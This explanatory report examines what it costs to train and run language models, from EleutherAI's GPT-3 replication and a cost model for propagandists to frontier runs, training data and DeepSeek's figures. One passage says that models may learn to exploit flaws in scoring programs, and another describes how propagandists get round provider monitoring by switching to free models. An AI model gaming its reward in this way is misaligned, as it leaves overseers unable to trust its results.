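Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that a shortage of chips had held the group back more than a shortage of skill. Cottier thought it slightly more likely than not that with enough chips the group could have matched GPT-3 by February 2022. Beginners would have had more trouble, because these volunteers had already trained several smaller models and had advice from researchers at leading laboratories.

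Even Meta's engineers had to restart training several times and change the settings as they went. They published their logbook, which The Next Web describes as full of server crashes and hardware failures. Problems like these make a group without experienced staff pay for the same computing more than once.

### Would a propagandist pay for a model?

The cost of training a model deters only people who would otherwise want to train one. Musser, then a researcher at Georgetown University, asked when using a language model for propaganda on social media would be cost-effective, and whether a propagandist would ever want to train one.

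He began with the cost of human writers. From reports and job advertisements about Russian "troll farms", he took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour. Across these ranges a post costs 44 cents on average. In his main scenario a model drafts the posts and a person approves or rejects them:

cost per usable post = (w ÷ (αL) + c) ÷ p

Here w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster a person reviews a draft than writes a post, c is the cost of running the model for one draft, and p is the share of drafts good enough to use. With values from the middle of Musser's ranges (w = $5.47, L = 15, α = 6 and c = 1 cent) and three-quarters of the drafts usable, a post costs about 9 cents, compared with 36 cents for a person writing without the model. Musser puts the average saving over 10 million posts at about $3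 million. On average, the model starts to save money once a quarter of its drafts are usable.

Training a custom model is much harder to justify. Musser assumed that a propagandist could either spend $600 adapting a free model until 85 per cent of its drafts were usable, or spend $4.6 million training one whose drafts were all usable. The better model saves only about a cent a post, because people still have to review everything. The propagandist would recover the extra cost after about 410 million posts, with a range of 82 million to 1.1 billion.

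Very few operations are that large. Musser cites an estimate that the Chinese government fabricates 448 million comments a year, but he doubts that even China would benefit. Many separate officials write the comments, so no single office would recover the cost, and someone might release a better free model before the investment paid off.

The break-even point falls in proportion to the training cost, so at $416,000 it would be about 37 million posts, which a large state operation might reach. But free models have also improved, and if all of a free model's drafts are usable, a custom model saves no money, however little it costs to train.

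Free models also weaken the supervision that OpenAI kept by selling GPT-3 as a service. Musser assumed that each time a company closes a propagandist's account, a worker spends between half an hour and two hours setting up another. If the only alternative is to write posts by hand, good monitoring can add up to about $3.5 million to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts. If a free model works 90 per cent as well as the commercial one, the propagandist switches to it before the extra cost reaches $250,000, and if it works equally well, monitoring adds no cost.

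Running a free model is cheap too. Cottier estimated that in 2022 someone could produce 150 million words with BLOOM by renting hardware for a day at a cost of $240. The same amount of text from OpenAI's service cost about $4,000. To produce text equal to 1 per cent of all tweets for a year, a propagandist would have needed about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for staff.

Musser's results depend on limited wage data, nearly all of it Russian, and leave out the cost of running fake accounts, which can exceed the cost of writing. Propagandists also don't always choose the cheapest method. In 2023 researchers noticed networks of Twitter accounts posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, evidently because their operators had tried to use the commercial service and hadn't checked the output. Monitoring can still catch operators who choose a convenient service over a cheaper one.

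### EleutherAI's objection

EleutherAI released its model to everyone and rejected the idea that restricting access prevents harm. Black and colleagues argued that companies and governments rich enough to train a large language model are far more likely to do large-scale harm with one than a random individual is. They also pointed out that opponents of release do not propose to give up such models themselves. If EleutherAI is right, a high training cost limits the technology to the organizations most likely to misuse it.

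Musser's figures on state propaganda give this some support. Using data that Twitter published about accounts it removed between 2018 and 2021, he estimated that accounts linked to Serbia and Saudi Arabia posted about 17 million tweets each, Turkey's 15 million, Egypt's 7 million, Iran's 5.5 million and Russia's 5 million. Accounts linked to the United Arab Emirates, China, Venezuela and Cuba posted between 2 and 5 million each. Operations of this size need paid staff and large networks of accounts, which few individuals have. But the data cover only operations that Twitter caught and linked to states, so they don't measure how much harm individuals did.

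The same list is also evidence against EleutherAI's conclusion. Of those ten countries, only China was home to any of the GPT-3-like models in Cottier's survey. Some of the others could easily have afforded $10 million, but by Musser's reckoning they had little reason to spend it on a model for propaganda. A free model gives them the ability without that expense. If governments are the main danger, publishing a model removes a cost that had kept most of these governments from having one.

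Comparing one government with one random individual also leaves out the number of individuals. If a million people download a model and one in 100,000 of them wants to do serious harm, ten dangerous people have it. Ten people could produce little propaganda compared with a state that employs hundreds of writers, but they would matter a great deal if the model could help one person make a biological weapon, because that kind of harm does not require a large staff. EleutherAI's judgement was reasonable for GPT-NeoX-20B, which it released in 2022 and which was weaker than GPT-3. That judgement becomes harder to defend as free models help one person do more.

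## GPT-4 and its successors: what the leaders spend

OpenAI disclosed almost nothing about how it trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, so outsiders can only estimate the model's cost from the chips OpenAI probably used and how long it used them. Ben Cottier, who had studied the spread of GPT-3, estimated such costs with colleagues at Stanford University and at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. They counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten with the most training compute at its release. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) gives estimates for 45 such models. A revised version of their full paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), covers 41, dating from October 2015 to the end of 2023.

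The most expensive models were GPT-4, whose final training run cost an estimated $40 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra, at an estimated $30 million. The cost of a frontier run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

### Three ways to price a model

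A company that owns its chips still has them when a training run ends. The run costs it only the value that the chips lose in the meantime, plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28 per cent of their value a year as better ones come out, which gives:

hardware cost ≈ value of the chips at the start × 0.32 × years of training

At a continuous depreciation rate of 0.32 a year, hardware loses 28 per cent of its value over a full year. GPT-4's hardware cost an estimated $800 million to buy. If it was two years old when training began, it was worth about $420 million by then, and a three-month run would have used up about $34 million of that. Electricity brings the total close to $40 million.

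Multiplying the chip-hours by a cloud company's rental price gave cost estimates about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues think this overstates the cost for most leading developers, who rarely pay the list price. The estimated growth rate was nearly the same with this method, at 2.5 times a year.

For GPT-3, Meta's copy of it, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, they also estimated the cost of the whole project. They assumed that total computing, including experiments and failed attempts, was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For staff, they counted the contributors each developer had listed, guessed how much of their time each had given, and applied typical industry pay. Hardware made up 47 to 64 per cent of the total, staff 29 to 49 per cent and energy 2 to 6 per cent. The highest staff figure, for Gemini Ultra with its 941 listed contributors, is probably too high. Much of the staff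 cost is company stock rather than cash. Without the stock, staff account for a third of the total or less.

By this method, the estimated hardware cost of the whole project rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4. But in 2022 Cottier estimated that all of GPT-3's computing cost $49 million. The earlier study used rental prices and allowed for more experiments, which probably explains most of the difference. An estimate for a single model can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten, and the growth rates are more trustworthy than the dollar amounts.

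Anyone cloud companies turn away has to buy the hardware instead of renting it for a few months, and for GPT-4 the hardware would have cost 20 times as much as the training run. Cloud companies that check who their large customers are can therefore make training much more expensive for a criminal than for a legitimate start-up.

### From GPT-4 to Grok 4

Epoch AI has continued these estimates. The largest training run it knew of in July 2026 was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier. Epoch AI put the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 1,600 times GPT-3's training compute. It took an estimated 246 million H100 chip-hours, compared with 6.4 million for Llama 3 70B, and cost $490 million, or about $2 per chip-hour.

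That is about 12 times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, so the highest known cost grew by a factor of about 2.9 a year. The comparison is loose because $2 an hour looks like a rental price. If GPT-4's run would have cost about $80 million to rent, the growth was closer to 2.2 times a year. Training compute has grown faster than cost because chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

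It is hard to tell whether anyone has already spent $1 billion on a single training run. Leading developers disclose so little that Epoch AI has had limited data on their runs since early 2025. No run larger than Grok 4's is known, but this is probably due to secrecy, since the same companies' total spending has kept rising steeply.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending has since grown about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and took in $11.6 billion in revenue. The planned $567 billion covers future compute and infrastructure, under contracts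 that run for up to 20 years.

OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a rough conversion turns those figures into an equivalent number of H100 chips:

| End of year | OpenAI's capacity (gigawatts) | Equivalent in H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | about 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | about 400,000 |
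| 2025 | 1.9 | about 1.7 million |

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

Companies can raise such sums well before they earn them. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025, when it announced a $50 billion building programme. Investors and banks later provided nearly $50 billion of debt for it, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* They were lending against future sales, which a group planning to misuse a model in secret would not have.

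Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Many of the other companies and cloud providers that had the rest have enough chips for a very large training run, so there are few frontier developers partly because few companies have chosen to compete.

### Most of the computing goes on experiments

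At the end of 2025, OpenAI had enough chips to supply the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about six days. In practice no company can put all its chips to work on one model, but even a record training run is small compared with a leader's total capacity.

Research uses more of that capacity than serving customers does. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that about a tenth of it, $500 million, went to final runs. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that serving customers took less than a third of that. If final runs took the same share of research compute as at OpenAI, Anthropic spent at least $400 million on them in those six months.

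A company at the frontier has no one to copy, so it cannot skip the experiments. It also pays more for each useful operation in them than in a final run, where engineers try to keep every chip busy. This is because chips sit idle between experiments, during debugging and after failed jobs.

A newcomer who wants to overtake the leaders would therefore have to spend several billion dollars a year for several years, and the final training run would be a small part of that. Followers spend far less. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, each between 3 and 5 per cent of OpenAI's figure. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, became famous for an even lower figure, but it covered only a final training run.

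### How GPT-5 could take less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at most difficult tasks, particularly mathematics and programming, but outside estimates suggest it took less compute to train.

OpenAI developed GPT-4.5 using the older approach of improving a model mainly by making it larger and pre-training it on more text. In September 2024 the company had introduced its first reasoning models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Developers then spent little compute on this kind of post-training compared with pre-training, so multiplying it still cost little and improved the models a great deal.

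Suppose one model takes 100 units of compute for pre-training and 2 for post-training, and a smaller one takes 30 and 20. The smaller model uses about half as much total compute but ten times as much post-training, and it may well be better at solving problems. A developer could give the larger model as much practice in post-training, but each attempt would cost more because generating text costs more for models with more parameters. The training would also take longer, and OpenAI had competitors to keep up with.

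Developers cannot repeat this saving indefinitely, because once post-training makes up a large part of the total, multiplying it again is as expensive as multiplying pre-training used to be. Training compute is a good guide to ability only among models trained in similar ways. Ranking models by training compute would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5.

### Electricity is cheap, but a gigawatt is hard to get

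Training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price for a large industrial customer, that would cost about $19 million, or 4 per cent of the $490 million.

The harder problem is delivering so much power to one place. Gemini Ultra needed about 35 megawatts. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues projected from the trend that AI supercomputers would need about a gigawatt by 2029, enough for roughly a million American homes. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centres were already approaching that by November 2026. To get that much power, a developer needs permission to connect to the grid, and the utility may have to build new lines and substations or wait for transformers. Cottier and colleagues warned that such hurdles could hold back AI development even though energy is a small part of its cost.

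Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Companies that can afford this still look for sites that already have power. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for itself, and part of its successor. Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than it spent on compute in all of 2025, and Epoch AI suspects that the price includes a large premium. Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres, but Forlini reports that its partners will secure the land and power.

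The need for power does little to stop developers behind the frontier. At Grok 4's rate of about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per chip-hour, the 4,096 chips that could train a 70-billion-parameter model in 45 days would draw about 5 megawatts, a seventh of what Gemini Ultra needed. Many existing data centres can supply that. Power mainly limits who can compete at the frontier, and it is another reason frontier training sites are hard to hide.

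### Do the richest stay ahead?

By Pilz and colleagues' reasoning, the richest developers can keep or even widen their lead. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expect the lead to shrink. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer whose budget grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000. Both train on the same kind of text, and both benefit equally from cheaper chips (1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year) and better algorithms (2.8 times as much effect per operation). They take the relation between loss and compute from earlier research:

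loss = 1.7 + 1,070 ÷ C^0.155

Here C is effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations, and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.9 times a year and the leader's 14 times. With a starting budget of $1,000 each, which buys about 10^20 FLOP, the formula gives these results:

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek model's loss above 1.7 | Leader's loss above 1.7 | Gap |
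|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $67,000 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap in loss between the leader and the meek developer peaks after about three years and then closes, even though the leader ends up spending hundreds of thousands of times as much. It closes because the leader has almost no removable loss left, while the meek developer is still catching up. With the smaller scaling exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020, the gap takes about ten years to peak.

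But the same equations support Pilz and colleagues if one measures the lead in time. After ten years the meek model has the effective compute that the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. The delay grows by almost half a year every year. Defenders care about the delay because it is the time they have to prepare. A shrinking gap in loss matters more to a customer deciding whether an expensive model is worth the money.

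The delay could grow more slowly if the leaders' budgets do. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies have expanded partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which they can do for only a few more years. After that, fourfold yearly growth in their compute would require the whole industry's investment, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

To link loss to ability, Gundlach and colleagues fitted a curve to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. On that measure the leader's advantage also grows and then fades. It lasts longer when a task has several steps and the model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at 95 per cent of steps completes a 20-step task 36 per cent of the time, while one that succeeds at 90 per cent completes it 12 per cent of the time. Many kinds of misuse, such as breaking into a company's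 network, involve long chains of steps, so a small difference in reliability can matter a great deal.

The real-world evidence for convergence mostly concerns the price of using a model. Gundlach and colleagues found that models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had quickly approached the best scores on a harder version of MMLU. They lacked good data on what those models cost to train, so they used the number of parameters as a rough substitute. By that measure, the gap between small models and the best ones looked constant or even seemed to widen, and they called the result inconclusive. A company can charge little for a model that was expensive to train, so falling prices do not show that models that are cheap to train are catching up.

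They also name exceptions to their argument. They assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning and artificial training data can teach a model skills that people never wrote down, and they are unsure whether their conclusions hold for models trained these ways. A tiny difference in loss can also hide a large difference in ability, because few words in ordinary text depend on, say, knowing arithmetic. And in a contest, the stronger side can look for situations its opponent handles badly, so a small advantage may decide who wins, at least until both sides play almost perfectly.

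Those exceptions cover much of what worries people about misuse, because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning and computer security is a contest between attackers and defenders. Even so, a direct comparison of cyber abilities suggests that the leaders are only a short way ahead. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of these abilities was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models. Z.ai has a large research budget, in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but it spends much less than the leaders, and anyone can download its model.

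## FineWeb: the cost of training data

A developer with plenty of chips still needs enough text to use them well. DeepMind found that GPT-3 had too little text for its size. Its results give a rule of thumb that a given amount of training compute produces the best model when the dataset has about 20 tokens for each parameter. By that rule, GPT-3 should have trained on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. To make the best use of a hundred times as much compute, a developer needs ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text.

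Under DeepMind's loss formula, a developer with no more text than GPT-3 had cannot get its text penalty below 0.25, however large its model. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens has a text penalty of 0.08 and a parameter penalty of 0.08. Together these are less than 0.25, so the model is better than anything the first developer could train, even with unlimited chips. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) treats training on the same text several times as equivalent to having two to five times as much text. Even then, the first developer would need a vastly larger model to catch up.

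Developers train many recent models on more text than the rule recommends, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a larger one. Llama 3 70B used about ten times the recommended amount. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a dataset of 10.6 trillion tokens. The start-up Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, 57 times as many as GPT-3, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026).

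Most of this text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has saved copies of public websites since 2007 and lets anyone download them, so an outsider does not have to build a web crawler. But the copies are full of menus, advertisements, gibberish and repeated pages. Developers treated their methods for cleaning such text as trade secrets, and even Meta, which published Llama 3's parameters, kept its dataset private.

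### From 96 web crawls to 15 trillion tokens

In 2024 Hugging Face released FineWeb, a free dataset of 15 trillion tokens of English web text. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they made it from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. They extracted the text from the raw pages, blocked adult sites, kept only English text and removed pages that failed basic checks for quality and repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained at this stage.

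They then looked for near-copies. Their software split each page into overlapping sequences of five words and computed 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. The chance that any one fingerprint matches on two pages equals s, the share of their sequences that the pages have in common. If all eight fingerprints match in at least one group, the software treats the pages as duplicates:

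chance of detection = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

Two pages that share half their sequences have a 5 per cent chance of being detected as duplicates. The chance rises to 77 per cent for pages that share three-quarters of their sequences, and to over 99.9 per cent for pages that share nine-tenths.

When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained with the duplicates left in. They had assumed that removing more duplicates would always help. To find out why it had helped so little, they trained one model on the text they had kept from a 2013 snapshot and another on text they had discarded from it. The discarded text produced the better model, because the kept text had more advertisements and lists of keywords. They therefore removed duplicates only within each snapshot, which left 20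 trillion tokens and gave better results.

The last step was to filter out more bad pages. An older dataset, C4, excluded every line that did not end in punctuation. That filter improved models but removed about 30 per cent of the tokens. Penedo and colleagues compared better and worse text on more than 50 statistics, derived 16 possible filters and kept the three that helped most. One drops pages where 12 per cent or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, removing only 10 per cent of the tokens. After applying these three and some of C4's milder filters, they were left with 15 trillion tokens.

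They tested each choice by training small models that differed only in their data and comparing the models' average scores on eight standard tests. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and usually trained on 28 billion tokens. Training over 70 models took about 80,000 H100-hours, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour. As the 2013 snapshot showed, a sensible-looking rule can make a dataset worse, so a developer without a published recipe has to run such experiments too.

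Penedo and colleagues also made a smaller dataset, FineWeb-Edu. They had Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages for educational value and trained a small program to imitate its ratings. Running that program on all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours, or $12,000 at the same price, and they kept the 1.3 trillion tokens it rated highest. A test model trained on this text scored 37 per cent on the MMLU exam, compared with 33 per cent for one trained on ordinary FineWeb. It needed 38 billion tokens to reach a score that a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that exam, reached after 300 billion. That is about an eighth of the compute, but the result comes from small models on one exam, and educational text suits exams particularly well.

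### What an outsider can download

Anyone may use both datasets, even commercially, and Hugging Face also published its software and test models. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a run that used 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, less than a thousandth of the total. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the whole dataset would suit a model with 750 billion parameters. Training such a model would take 6.75 × 10^25 FLOP. At the prices and utilisation used earlier for Llama-sized models, that would cost about $95 million, so a small group would run out of money long before it had used all the text.

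Some later datasets are smaller but carry less legal risk. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) presents a free collection of about 523 billion tokens, all under permissive licences. It includes 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training dataset contains, and the rest is mainly English and computer code. A developer can now get more text than GPT-3 was trained on without using material whose owners might object.

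The Pile, a well-known free dataset from EleutherAI, was taken offline over copyright. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) recounts how it drew criticism for including copyrighted books. Its replacement, the Common Pile, has 8 terabytes of text in the public domain or under open licences. Such disputes matter to a company that wants to sell its model, but a criminal can ignore them and use an old copy of the Pile.

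### How much public text remains

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They counted only text good enough for training and allowed for repeated use. FineWeb is about 5 per cent of that stock.

"Will we run out of data?" gave an 80 per cent chance that developers would start using all public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that text would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times the estimate for Grok 4. Developers who train on five times as much text as the rule recommends would run out by 2027. The leading developers do not disclose how much text they use, so outsiders cannot tell how close they are to using it all.

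These forecasts can change a lot. In 2022 the same team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They raised their estimate after researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could be better for training than books and scientific papers. The stock of text also differs by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that only 1.3 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and the Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

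A shortage of public text would affect the leading developers first and might help others catch up, since everyone can use the same web text. The leading developers have responded by paying for data that others do not have.

### Experts, synthetic text and simulated offices

Developers can get more text by generating it. For Trinity Large, the data company DatologyAI produced over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages.

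Developers also pay people to write examples. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project at Mercor, an American data company, on which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They spent hours on each question, writing an ideal answer and a detailed list of what made it good. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Recruiters offer lawyers $400 an hour for this kind of work, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

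Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that develop foundation models. The Information found the figures in a financial document, and 茄子 (2026) summarised its report in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its experts.

The third kind of paid data is the reinforcement learning environment, a simulated workplace in which a model practises tasks and a program scores each attempt. An environment might be a copy of Excel, and a task might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw figures. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at model developers and their suppliers for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026), and collected these prices:

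| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring program | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |

Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, still far less than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI's research computing alone was projected to cost in 2026. Individual tasks also cost less to buy than to train on. Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training on one task uses about $2,400 worth of compute. A thousand tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million to buy and about $2.4 million to train on.

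Chinese developers pay similar prices. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that they pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of what one user did in an app, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete piece of office work.

Money does not guarantee good data. A model learns by comparing its better and worse attempts, so it learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves. It may also learn to exploit flaws in the scoring program. Even well-known tasks can be faulty. 硅星人 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and that a check of 138 of the problems found serious faults in 59.4 per cent.

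Some data of each kind is free. Nvidia, which sells more chips when more people train models, publishes much of it. According to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company released its post-training software and a collection of environments called NeMo Gym. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) also releases the worked proofs and practice problems used to train a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a free Nvidia dataset of synthetic questions and answers on science, mathematics and code, but anyone who publishes a model trained on it must follow the licences of the Chinese models that generated it.

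Expert-written material and detailed copies of office software mostly remain private, but a follower can buy some of the same data as a leader. Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights, so a developer that accepts non-exclusive rights pays far less. One supplier, Mercor, plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and sell to Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. A criminal would have more trouble buying data, because suppliers have a few large customers and would probably ask who was buying. The data could also be stolen. Mercor suffered a leak of 4 terabytes in 2026, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

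### Better data or better algorithms?

Better data may explain more of the fall in training costs than new algorithms, which researchers often credit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model design and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on different combinations of design and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and newer designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

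In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI also attributes most of the gains to data. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, differ too little in design to account for such large savings. Over the same period, developers spent billions of dollars replacing raw web text with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the skills they wanted.

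Ho is not certain, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress. He thinks part of the explanation is also that a few design changes save more compute in larger training runs. Patel and Han's experiment would miss much of that effect because their largest runs used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so their result is good evidence about small models but weaker evidence about frontier models.

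All of Patel and Han's datasets were public, so anyone can get the twelvefold saving by downloading them. Private data spreads less easily, because an engineer who changes jobs can remember a training method but not a million graded tasks. If the leading developers' recent gains come mainly from such data, outsiders will be slower to match them than they were to match GPT-3. Outsiders can make up for some of the missing data by training on a stronger model's outputs, but Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that they will probably still need their own training environments, because models develop broad reasoning skills largely through trial and error.

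How much the cost of training data protects against misuse probably depends on the subject. A program can cheaply check whether code runs or an attack on a test computer succeeds, and programming tasks are among the most plentiful training tasks. Checking advice about a biology experiment takes an expert or a laboratory, so someone who wanted a model for that purpose would find less free data to train it on.

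## DeepSeek-V3 and R1: what the low price did and did not include

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. On many tests V3 came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which OpenAI and Anthropic had released earlier that year. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, made by training V3 to reason through problems at length. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Anyone could download V3 and R1.

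Investors sold technology shares that month because they feared that cheap models threatened Nvidia and the leading developers, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. GPT-4's final training run had cost an estimated $40 million, so DeepSeek's figure seemed to show that a few million dollars was now enough to train a frontier model.

### The published figures

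The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the chip-hours for each stage of V3's training on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek disclosed R1's costs in September 2025, in the supplement to a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
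|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| R1 total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 that many news outlets gave as the cost of R1 covers only what DeepSeek added to V3, as reported in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Together the two models cost about $5.9 million. The outlets compared the $294,000 alone with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that training his company's models cost "much more" than $100 million.

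### Checking the compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert handles every token. The experts the router doesn't pick do no arithmetic for that token, so they add nothing to the training compute. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?*, the experts the router chooses from hold 653 billion of the parameters. Each token uses one in 32 of those parameters, or about 20 billion, and the parts of the network that every token uses bring the total used per token to 37 billion.

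DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Applying the rule to all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chips would have had to run at four times their peak speed to do that much work in the reported time.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. Epoch AI found no evidence of this and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high. Assuming that an H800 can do 1.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision DeepSeek used, the reported hours imply that the chips ran at only about 23 per cent of their peak speed. A company that wanted to understate its costs would more plausibly have reported fewer hours.

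Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million H100-hours to train (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). That is 11 times as many as V3 took, and would cost about $62 million at $2 an hour, yet V3 did better on most tests. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The number of active parameters therefore accounts for almost all of the difference in chip-hours. By the compute rule, each chip did about 1.2 × 10^18 useful operations an hour in both runs.

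### How DeepSeek saved computing

Using few experts at a time saves a lot of arithmetic, but the router may send too much work to a few of them, leaving some chips overloaded and others idle. Developers usually discourage this by adding a penalty to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias that affects only the router's choice. After every training step, the software adjusts these biases to make overloaded experts slightly less likely to be chosen and underused ones slightly more likely.

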